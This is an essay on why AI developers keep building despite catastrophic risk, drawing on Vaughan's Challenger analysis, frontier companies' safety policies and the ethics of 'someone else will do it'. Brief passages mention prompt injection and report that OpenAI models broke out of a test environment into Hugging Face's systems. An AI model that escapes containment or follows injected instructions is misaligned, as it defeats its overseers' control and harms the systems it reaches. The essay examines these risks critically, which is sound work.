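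OpenAI adopted a similar clause on 15 April 2025, in a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its most capable models need. The clause says OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

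This reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. If a rival's model already helps people make a biological weapon, someone who wants that help can get it even if OpenAI withholds its own. But if the danger is that an AI system will escape its developer's control, a second poorly guarded system adds another chance of disaster. The promise to stay ahead of the rival on safety also requires little when the rival is careless.

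On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and made some of its promises to delay depend on its competitors. An appendix commits the company to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, it will delay as long as it needs to match their safety. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better safeguard if the cost was comparable, though not necessarily to delay while doing so.

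Neither commitment to delay covers the case in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. In that case the pressure to hurry is greatest and waiting would cost a company most. It is easy to imagine, because so little separates the leading companies. Anthropic said in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which it also uses to define a highly capable model, so the omission now matters more. An amendment of 2 April 2026 partly addressed the omission by adding that Anthropic might pause in other circumstances too, and the current version says that it would "strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic would still decide for itself whether to pause.

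Anthropic no longer promises to stop alone. In its current policy, it argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. A country might similarly refuse to stop alone because its rival would race ahead, but in the case of companies, one government could impose rules on most of those involved.

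Amodei also argues that a leading company can improve the others. In his November essay, which thezvi quotes at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Competition for staff could spread good practice this way. Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Thezvi accepts that the recruiting effect is real, but objects that Anthropic's presence at the front also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place.

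A company with sincere worries and one that wanted only profit could both refuse to stop alone, so Anthropic's refusal does not show which kind it is. The two would be more likely to differ over a law that bound every company. The Tech Trenches post mocks Anthropic's earlier promise to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it a promise the company would never have to keep. It also reports that Amodei now wants Congress to make all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has begun to wait 14. During that wait, Anthropic does not use a new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. It may still use the model for safety research, and the rule does not stop it from selling the model. If Congress copied that arrangement, companies could keep earning money during the wait, so supporting the law would cost Anthropic much less than supporting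 a halt.

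## How does risk come to look normal inside an organisation?

Katja Grace's calculation starts from the builder's own estimate of the risk. Few employees can work out that estimate alone, so they rely on test results, what colleagues think and how things went last time. If a builder's estimate gradually falls to a tenth of what it was, the case for stopping becomes ten times weaker, even though the builder is no greedier and the real danger may not have changed.

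The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way a whole organisation can gradually come to accept risk. People accept a warning sign once, nothing terrible happens, and they judge the next one by what they accepted before. She developed the idea while studying how NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger.

### The official story of Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger took off on 28 January 1986 and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had burned through the O-rings, the rubber seals between the segments of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). The company's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and it was 36°F (2°C) at lift-off, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

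A presidential commission found that NASA had kept flying the shuttle for years even though its O-rings often came back damaged. It also accused managers of breaking rules about reporting safety concerns to their superiors. The managers had an obvious motive to avoid delays, which were expensive because NASA had won funding for the shuttle by promising Congress that it would largely pay for itself, partly by launching commercial satellites. The press and most of the public concluded that the managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule.

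Vaughan, too, first believed that the Challenger accident was a case of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recalls wanting to include it in a comparison of such cases. The chapter she planned became a 500-page book, published ten years after the accident, which argued that nobody had committed misconduct.

### What Vaughan found in the archive

The commission had made NASA hand over its records on the boosters. The National Archives held more than 122,000 pages of them, along with about 9,000 pages of interviews by government investigators. Vaughan first checked the three most controversial apparent rule violations against NASA's procedures. Thirteen months into the project, she realised that the managers had followed the rules in all three cases.

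In 1985, for example, NASA put a "launch constraint" on the boosters after serious O-ring damage, and a manager then waived it before every remaining flight that year. Commission members were furious because they thought he had ignored a ban on flying. At NASA, however, a launch constraint meant that a part needed extra review, and a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception after that review. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was just as shocked to find the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, and compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on the charts for other parts. The shuttle was experimental, and engineers had to state before each flight whether the risks they could not remove were acceptable.

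This means the managers did not break the rules, but it casts doubt on the rules themselves. If people can waive a safeguard before every flight by getting the right signatures, it may reassure them more than it protects anyone.

Vaughan then reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 onwards and found a recurring sequence. Engineers found damage after a flight and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, concluded that the seals could tolerate that much, and recommended flying. When the next flight returned safely, the amount of damage they had accepted became a precedent. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had produced many of these analyses themselves, and until the night before the launch they had agreed with the managers that the risk was acceptable.

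The commission missed this partly because it had only three months. It relied on investigators to suggest witnesses, and they already knew how the launch had ended. Of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the discussion on the eve of the launch, the commission called only the seven who had opposed launching.

### Why nobody stopped

Vaughan attributed the drift to three causes working together. The first was the culture that the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters created through their work. They expected some damage, because the shuttle was a new design and NASA reused its parts. Most flights had no O-ring damage at all, and when damage did appear, the engineers could usually find a local cause and fix it. Several clean flights would follow, which seemed to confirm that the fix had worked. The damage would have been a much stronger warning if it had come all at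 once or followed an obvious pattern.

Vaughan called the second cause the culture of production. Engineers learn in training that they will have to compromise between cost, schedule and safety, so doing it did not feel like wrongdoing. NASA's tight budget made these compromises more frequent. One booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the O-rings. If a parachute failed, an expensive booster sank, whereas eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

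The third cause, structural secrecy, explains why outsiders did not intervene. Vaughan meant that the ordinary structure of a large organisation hides information, even if nobody is trying to conceal it. NASA had a demanding series of reviews before each launch. At the lowest level, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the highest level, the material had been cut to two pages and ten minutes, and the doubts had disappeared. Senior officials could question only what the people below them chose to present.

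Vaughan (1998) writes in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that all three causes affected the final discussion. Thirty-four people at three sites took part by telephone, without video. The contractor's engineers had prepared their charts in a hurry, with errors, and NASA's managers harshly criticised the analysis. The contractor's team then left the line to confer and came back recommending a launch. Its engineers still objected, but nobody at the other sites knew this, and the engineers did not know that people there were expecting a cancellation. All but one of the engineers thought the cold would cause more damage but not a catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe kept quiet because NASA's customs did not give him the standing to speak.

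After the accident, two investigators who were not engineers plotted temperature against O-ring damage for every flight, and the connection was clear. The engineers had the data all along but had not thought to make that chart.

Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, and most of them corrected only minor facts. Their approval is limited support for her account, since they had good reason to welcome one that called the disaster a mistake. The exception was Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who had argued hardest against the launch. He told her, "You make us sound like puppets." His complaint is fair and close to the one Dennis Wrong made about sociology in general. Boisjoly worked in the same culture as his colleagues and still objected to the launch, so the culture cannot have determined what each person did, though it helps to explain why his objection failed.

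### The amoral calculator and the limits of punishment

The official story treated NASA's managers as what legal scholars call amoral calculators, people who break a rule when they expect to gain more than they would lose from the penalty. Vaughan objected that this model explains how people weigh gains against losses, but not how they come to see something as a loss in the first place. NASA's managers could have weighed everything correctly and still launched, because they did not think they were likely to lose the shuttle.

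Vaughan also thought researchers had assumed the amoral-calculation model more often than they had tested it. In one review of seventeen cases of misconduct by public bodies, officials had carefully weighed costs and benefits in only two. But some cases of deliberate calculation are well documented. Executives at American electrical manufacturers fixed prices although they knew it was illegal, and Ford compared the cost of redesigning its Pinto car with the value of the lives that a safer design would save. Vaughan suspected normalization had played a part even there, since the price-fixers were doing what their industry considered normal, but she accepted that amoral calculation explains many incidents.

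The dispute matters because a threat of punishment deters people only if they think they may be doing something punishable. An engineer who sincerely believes a launch is safe has no reason to think about prison. Vaughan still wanted to punish people who cause harm, so that they answer for it publicly and compensate the victims. But she worried that everyone would then consider the problem solved, even though the next person in the job would have the same budget and deadlines. A large fine could make things worse by leaving the organisation even shorter of money.

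NASA's later history supports Vaughan's argument. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam insulation struck the wing during launch. Vaughan served on the investigation board, and its report made findings similar to hers about Challenger. At a NASA lunch, a woman in tears told Vaughan she could not believe they had done it again.

Vaughan proposed that regulators visit workplaces often, because outsiders may notice what insiders take for granted. She also proposed that regulators make senior managers set goals the organisation has the resources to meet. Punishment would be more useful here, because the executives who set the schedule might weigh up the penalties even if engineers never do. Penalties aimed at those executives could change the conditions in which everyone else works.

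### Is AI development drifting in the same way?

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the leading AI companies have the features that preceded the loss of Challenger. They also draw on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in disaster. Investigators would seldom study an organisation so closely if it had drifted and then corrected itself.

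Barkett and colleagues look for four things, beginning with production pressure. Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle, and they conclude that anyone who wants to wait now has to prove that waiting is necessary, as at NASA. There is plenty of evidence of the pressure, including what Anthropic told its investors, but much less that the burden of proof has shifted. They support that claim mainly with theoretical work, such as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, and do not examine any decision to release an AI model.

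The second is false assurance from past success. A model passes its tests, the company releases it and nothing terrible happens, so the model seems safe and the tests seem reliable. Barkett and colleagues call this inference logically invalid, which is slightly too strong. If each release carried a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, a company would get through twenty releases safely only about once in a hundred attempts, so twenty safe releases are good evidence that the risk is lower than that. But the company would get through all twenty about two times in three if the chance were 2 per cent, and 98 per cent of the time if it were 0.1 per cent. Twenty safe releases are therefore only weak evidence that the risk is small rather than serious, and weaker still if the next model can do things that the earlier ones could not.

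Johann Rehberger had already applied Vaughan's term to AI products in an essay that Willison (2025) discussed. The essay dealt with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system reads and follows. Willison had long worried that nobody would take this weakness seriously until it caused a disaster that made headlines.

Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Barkett and colleagues cite this as a sign that their concern is no longer hypothetical. The incident shows that a containment system was weaker than its designers thought, but to show normalization, they would also need evidence that staff had seen earlier, smaller failures and become used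 to them.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and oversaw the safety reports for twelve launches of its most advanced models before he resigned. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and relies on releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him attributing this approach to "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". NASA's engineers had a similar confidence, and each successful repair strengthened it. OpenAI replied that it does pause training or hold models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson is a single witness, and he left because he disagreed.

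Barkett and colleagues' evidence for structural secrecy, the third feature, comes largely from safety researchers who resigned in public. One was Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI and wrote in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Lawfare reports. This evidence does not fit Vaughan's concept very well. At NASA, senior officials never learned how serious the problem was. Leike was an executive who could take his concerns directly to the top, so his complaint sounds more like a complaint about managers who knew his opinion and had other priorities.

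Some journalists have alleged deliberate choices rather than drift. According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation argued that Sam Altman repeatedly gave low priority to safety commitments he had supported in public. That would make him closer to the amoral calculator than to Vaughan's engineers. The investigation relied partly on notes by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both now compete with Altman, so its claims deserve some caution. An outsider who sees only a model's early release cannot easily tell drift from a deliberate choice.

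The evidence is strongest for the fourth feature, weak outside oversight. AI companies write their own safety policies, carry out most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. Barkett and colleagues compare this with Boeing, whose own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the government regulator. The two cases are similar, though outside assessors have recently gained more access to some AI companies. Their word "erosion" fits less well, because Boeing's regulator gradually handed over its work, while AI companies have never had a comparable regulator.

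Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that much of their case rests on analogy. They write that they have no "smoking gun" because the full record of normalisation is available only after a disaster. The resignations and rewritten safety policies are consistent with drift, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. An O-ring is also easier to inspect than an AI model, whose developers may not be able to tell a warning sign from ordinary behaviour.

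One proposed test for telling drift from learning looks at what prompts companies to change their safety policies. Companies that are learning should revise them when new information about safety comes in, while companies that are drifting should loosen them in response to competitors' moves. The clauses that let OpenAI and Anthropic relax their requirements because of less careful rivals fit the pattern of drift. However, both companies published those clauses, and Anthropic explained its reasons at length. Normalization is supposed to happen without people noticing, and these look like open decisions about competition. The test therefore leaves out a third possibility, that a company sees the risk clearly and decides to accept it.

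### When harm is somebody else's job

Structural secrecy keeps information from people who might act on it. Dividing up the work can also stop people who have the information from acting on it, because they may not think doing so is their job.

Programmers build large systems out of modules, separate parts that others can use without knowing how they work inside. Widder (2023), in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*, explains that this lets people build things no one person could fully understand. It also means that the people who make a part may not know what it will become. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought someone outside their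 team should deal with it.

One technologist compared himself to someone who makes equipment for producing pipes. If a customer turned a pipe into a gun barrel, he did not know how he could prevent the harm, "because I didn't make the gun". An engineer who had built a machine translation demo knew that its results might be biased, but expected whoever used it next to know this too, and thought the client had the final responsibility. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence customers was glad that other staff dealt with those customers, because this let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

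Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was stating what he believed to be a fact, not making excuses. In this he resembled Vaughan's engineers rather than the amoral calculator. The interviewees could also see harm clearly when they stepped outside their professional role. One found it awkward when friends asked whether his work helped drones kill people, because he could not say that AI had never been used for that.

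In one case, looking at the material itself made a difference. A client wanted software to track garment workers' movements and supplied videos of them at work. One engineer, possibly the only person on her team to watch the videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night and realised that the system would report them whenever they took a break. Nobody on the team wanted the project, so they kept putting it off until the client gave up.

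Widder and Nafus focused mainly on developers who work several steps away from the final user. Frontier AI companies train their own models and also sell finished products, so they can't as easily claim not to know what their work is for. Their employees still specialise, though, and someone who makes training run faster may never look at the results of a safety test.

Newer studies find the same habit of shifting responsibility, but also some resistance to it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which each company that contributes to an AI system can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) finds that sharing responsibility between teams can have the same effect within a single organisation. In interviews for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), one developer first said responsibility belonged to no specific group, while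 another insisted that developers could not shift it onto their data.

In a survey for *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), almost all respondents agreed that developers should answer for mistakes their AI coding agents make. This need not contradict the interviews, because a mistake in code that a developer has asked for falls within the developer's own module, unlike what a customer later does with the software.

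### If everyone talks about the danger, how can it be hidden?

One objection to applying this to AI is that staff at the frontier companies discuss catastrophe constantly, and some of their chief executives do so in public. Altman and Elon Musk have agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Barkett and colleagues accept that people in AI safety are much more aware of the risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They answer that awareness is not enough if the organisation stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

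NASA's engineers talked about catastrophe too. In 1985 Boisjoly warned in a memo that the O-rings could cause one, and after the accident the commission took this as proof that managers had ignored a desperate warning. Vaughan found that "catastrophe" was an official category for the effects of a part's failure, and that it covered more than 700 shuttle parts. The word had become so routine that it no longer alarmed anyone. To tell one another that they were really worried, engineers said that something could mean "a long day" or "a bad day". An AI researcher who hears colleagues give their odds of extinction over lunch every week may likewise stop being alarmed.

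People can also worry about a danger in general and miss it in their own work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes an American system that identified patients who needed extra care. Its developers were explicitly concerned about racial bias. But they measured how ill people were by how much their care had cost, and because less money is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, the system underestimated their needs. Kroll and colleagues also think that talk of hypothetical future AI draws attention away from how existing systems fail.

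Talking about danger is easier than building precautions into everyday work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies. Eight got 10 per cent or less for risk culture, which includes safety drills and asking engineers about early warning signs. A company may do more than it writes down, so the scores are only a rough guide to practice. Staffing is another indication. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

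The objection is right that the two cases differ in an important way. On the night before the launch, even the engineers who opposed it mostly expected damaged seals rather than deaths. Evan Hubinger, by contrast, fears human extinction and stays at Anthropic, so he has not lost sight of the danger. Vaughan's account better explains colleagues who think the risk is small. It also better explains the many minor decisions people make without thinking about extinction, such as whether an odd test result should delay a release. Someone who expects a catastrophe and stays must have another reason for thinking the work is justified.

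## Are the reasons builders give sound?

Many builders carry on simply because they think the danger is small, or that AI will do enough good to justify the risk. If they sincerely believe this, their conduct makes sense without ambition, rivalry, habit or outside pressure.

### The belief that AI is worth the risk

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has led AI research at Google and Baidu, accepts that AI has harmful uses but says that warnings of a takeover and human extinction rest "less on science than science fiction". He wrote this in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter to readers of the newsletter The Batch.

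Some builders are eager as well as unworried. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize to automate the whole economy, expect full automation to bring cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. "We should be glad," they write in *The future of AI is already written*. They weigh these benefits against the loss of human jobs but do not discuss extinction. An AI professional interviewed for *Method, Mind, and Morality* saw no conflict between ethics and profit because he thought customers would refuse to use a model they couldn't trust.

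Even if the benefits of AI exceed the risks, builders may have good reason to wait, since they can often build a system later, when people may know better how to control it. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. In a world of 8 billion people, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points, even without counting future generations. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand can reasonably hurry, but someone who puts it at one in ten can do so only if they think another year of safety work would barely help.

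Ng suspects, as many do, that companies talk about the danger to attract investors and burden their competitors with regulation. He has also seen people give a mild warning, receive attention and praise for it, and become more alarmist. After repeating this a few times, they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they and other researchers were warning about AI before today's companies existed. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page in that supplement, also compares two statements by Sam Altman. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation and other concerns but left that threat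 out. The omission would be strange if talk of extinction were simply good for business.

Optimists have incentives too, since anyone who sells AI gains when the public thinks it is safe. But a surgeon who earns more by operating may still be right that a patient needs an operation. The fee is a reason to get a second opinion, but it isn't evidence about the patient's health. Ng writes that arguments about substance should carry the most weight, and his opponents in *If Anyone Builds It* make the same point about the motives of chief executives. Motives matter more when outsiders cannot check the argument, for example when only the company has seen its test results.

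### Telling belief from rationalisation

A person who rationalises finds reasons for something they already wanted to do, and may not notice that they are doing so. Rationalisation came up as a concern when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude. He explained his decision at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), and readers asked why he would accept shares in the company.

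An Anthropic employee in the discussion said they had argued internally for things that would cost the company money, and had never noticed their shares affecting what they said. Another reader replied that people are often unaware of what influences them. The employee conceded this, but thought their social circle, their secure, high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know biased them far more than the shares did.

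Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now. He admitted that he could lose a lot of money if Anthropic dropped out of the race, and that he wanted the money partly to give away and partly for his own security and family. He also said he would try to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably.

What people did, and when, is better evidence of their motives than what they say their motives are. Carlsmith had published his main views on AI before he worked for an AI company, so the job cannot have produced them. Beliefs are also more credible when people give something up for them. One of the professionals in *Method, Mind, and Morality* blocked a government project offered to his own company because he thought automating decisions about university scholarships was a very bad idea.

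Individual builders, like companies, can be tested by whether they support a law that binds everyone. A builder who opposes every such law may have good reasons, but "others will do it" cannot be the main one. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Carlsmith had not signed it when a reader asked him about it, because he was unsure about making public support a condition, but he said he favoured the right kind of global prohibition.

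### "Someone else will do it"

A scientist takes a job improving chemical weapons. He thinks it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do the work if he doesn't. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, considered this argument very hard to answer, especially for people who judge actions by their consequences. But if it is a good defence, it excuses almost anything, because somebody else is always willing to be a hired killer or a torturer.

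Glover separated this argument from the claim that one person's part is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No bandit now does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one lunch.

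His rule makes small contributions to AI look larger. Suppose a thousand people work on a project that adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction. Each person's equal share of that risk is a thousandth of a percentage point, which amounts to 80,000 deaths on average.

This does not answer the scientist, who claims the harm would be the same without him. Glover told him to look at what else would change. He could do useful research elsewhere, while the person who takes the weapons job might not have looked for useful work anyway. If he accepts, colleagues who respect him may think better of weapons research. If he refuses on principle, he slightly worsens its reputation and can campaign against it without seeming a hypocrite. Taking the job and secretly working slowly would mean years of deceit, which is hard to confine to one part of his life.

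These effects can be large when people influence one another. Glover compared them to a run on a currency, in which each person who sells gives others a reason to sell. But he didn't think the effects were always decisive. He thought an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospect of work might be right to take the job.

Bernard Williams had described almost exactly that person, whom he called George, in *Against Utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, his health is poor, and the strain of his wife having to work is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a job in chemical warfare research, which George opposes. If he refuses, it will go to someone without his scruples, who would probably pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian, who wants the best overall result, would say George should obviously accept.

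Williams doubted that this was right. He thought each of us is specially responsible for our own actions rather than other people's. He argued that George loses his integrity if he has to drop his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that useful. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) points out that Williams offers little help with deciding, beyond advising George to consult his commitments, and that utilitarians would ask whether those commitments are worth having.

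Glover thought that a person who keeps his own hands clean when others suffer as a result may be self-indulgent. He added that we often admire people who refuse to take part in wrongdoing, and then wrongly infer that refusing is always the best thing to do. We can admire George's character and still think he should have taken the job.

They also disagreed about whether refusals influence other people. Williams thought George was too obscure to set an example and that his colleagues had probably already made up their minds. Glover wrote that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Glover's view fits AI better. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, senior colleagues publicly endorsed his warning. Most AI researchers can also find other well-paid work, so they seldom face George's hardship.

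Whether someone else will do the work if one person refuses depends on how many people are qualified and how many of them also refuse. Suppose 100 people are qualified for 90 jobs. The company can fill every job if up to ten people refuse, but each further refusal leaves a job empty. Nobody knows in advance how many others will refuse. If every number from 0 to 19 is equally likely, one more refusal has an even chance of leaving a job empty.

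Top AI researchers have few substitutes. According to Drago's *Technocalvinism*, Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and reportedly had to add another 500 million before he accepted. Companies do not pay that much for someone they can easily replace. His effect on AI as a whole may be smaller than the price suggests, since Meta was partly buying an advantage over its rivals, and a researcher who moves between companies may change who leads more than how fast the field advances. Still, a leading researcher who left the field would probably slow it down. The replaceability argument is strongest for junior engineers, whose refusals also attract the least attention.

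### "Better us than them"

George's rival would have been more zealous than George, and many people at Anthropic make a similar argument about their company. Carlsmith's version is unusually frank. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He does not think its benefits currently justify that risk, whoever builds it, and says no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway.

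A careful company could lower the overall risk of catastrophe by building superintelligence before a careless one does, or by persuading others to take more care. But it also gives its rivals another competitor, and so a reason to hurry. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 10 per cent if a careful one does. If a careful company joins a race between careless ones and has a one in three chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20 per cent to about 16.7 per cent. But if its arrival makes everyone hurry and raises both risks by a quarter, the overall risk is about 20.8 per cent, higher than if it had stayed out. With these invented numbers, joining helps only if it raises both risks by less than a fifth.

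The result depends heavily on how much safer the careful company is. If its own risk is 19 per cent instead of 10, an increase of less than 2 per cent in everyone's risk cancels the benefit. Carlsmith thinks better of Anthropic's attitude to safety than of some competitors', but he doesn't think anyone has an adequate plan. The best available plan, as he describes it, amounts to getting lucky or having AI systems solve the problem in time. So a careful company could be safer than its rivals, but perhaps not by much.

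A builder that makes only a small difference directly could make up for it by influencing others. Carlsmith says that AI companies are well placed to share evidence of danger, set an example in testing and support regulation. Dario Amodei's claim that rivals copy practices that attract recruits is some evidence of this. One of Carlsmith's readers objected that many Anthropic employees seem to share Carlsmith's fears, but the company's lobbying does not appear to reflect them. Carlsmith thought he would plausibly push harder for regulation than Anthropic does.

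Some history supports the charge that careful companies speed up the race. Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Altman and Elon Musk, before the two founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. OpenAI's founders thought they would be safer than Google, and people who left OpenAI then founded Anthropic. Every company in the race can tell itself that the others are worse, but they can't all be right. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. Carlsmith feels worse when he imagines a world without the company, but he admits that he is less sure than he would like to be that it does more good than harm.

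A careful company must also be willing to stop, or its care will be worth little when it matters most. Carlsmith thinks it's possible that Anthropic should one day drop out of the race alone. His readers quoted Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, who said, speaking for himself, that he would want no part in continuing if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether a pause would lead governments and other companies to act, or just make them laugh. This is reasonable if stopping would hurt the company and achieve nothing, but it means a company could continue through a long period of serious doubt because it expected nobody to follow.

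Carlsmith adds that a person can do good inside a company that does harm overall, as a safety inspector might at a badly run chemical plant. This argument is stronger for safety researchers than for people who make the models more capable. But even a safety researcher lends the company some of their reputation. Carlsmith published his explanation partly so that people would not take his joining as approval of everything Anthropic does.

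### "It is inevitable"

Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize think humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. This is a stronger claim than that a particular rival will build AI. Their best evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The founders also quote Robert Merton on how common such discoveries are.

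They concede that societies can restrict a technology when a good substitute exists. The United States, for example, nearly gave up on nuclear power because it could burn coal and gas. But they say nobody can hold back a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, and they cite nuclear weapons. Human cloning is a possible counterexample, since countries have refrained from it. They reply that cloning would take decades to benefit anyone, so one generation's restraint proves little.

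Drago, who co-founded Workshop Labs, answers that people often leave an available technology unused or develop one before it pays. The Aztecs used wheels on toys but not for transport. Governments subsidised renewable energy long before it could compete with coal. Google published the design behind today's language models when keeping it secret might have been more profitable. He also says the theory can't be refuted, because its supporters can always decide afterwards that a neglected technology had no decisive advantage. That is a fair criticism of how they treat cloning, but a weaker one of the narrower claim that somebody will build a very profitable technology once many companies can.

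Drago finds it telling that Mechanize needs to recruit people for something it calls inevitable. Its essay does end by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". This isn't a contradiction, because people can hasten something that would have happened anyway, but it implies that they can also delay it. If learning to control superintelligence takes ten years and companies are on course to build it in five, a five-year delay would give people time to learn how to control it first, even if nobody could prevent it for ever. Inevitability alone gives no reason to hurry, so the case for speed depends entirely on the founders' other claim, that full automation is desirable.

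Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, rejects the idea that AI is inevitable. She told a Carnegie Council podcast that people have come to treat AI like the weather, where the only decision is whether to take an umbrella. But people make AI, she said, and have choices about it, "starting with the option of not building it". She worried most that policymakers may deal only with the consequences if they think they cannot change the cause. When her host, Kevin Maloney, suggested that talk of inevitability gives moral cover to a business decision, she agreed and pointed to the huge investments that depend on that story.

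Dignum is right that AI results from human decisions, but this doesn't show that anyone can stop it. Drivers cause traffic jams, but no single driver can end one. They need traffic lights or a toll, which somebody has to introduce for all of them. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* makes the related objection that the Mechanize essay ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. It also calls the essay an example of clever people inventing clever justifications for doing harm. That may or may not be true, but the objection about coordination would be just as strong if the essay were sincere.

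### Does pressure excuse anyone?

Suppose a builder does face strong pressure from employers, rivals and investors. Under the standard that the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) gives in *Designing Responsibility*, the builder is responsible for a result if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

He thinks officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they disliked their choices. Aristotle described a captain in a storm who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still decides what to do, and we can judge him by the options he had. An AI engineer who cannot stop a project may still be able to refuse one task, insist on another test or support colleagues who object. Someone whose visa depends on the job has fewer options and deserves less blame.

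Ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Thompson argues that failing to foresee the exact mistake doesn't excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when everyone has strong incentives to finish quickly. A company that has described those incentives to its investors would struggle to claim ignorance later.
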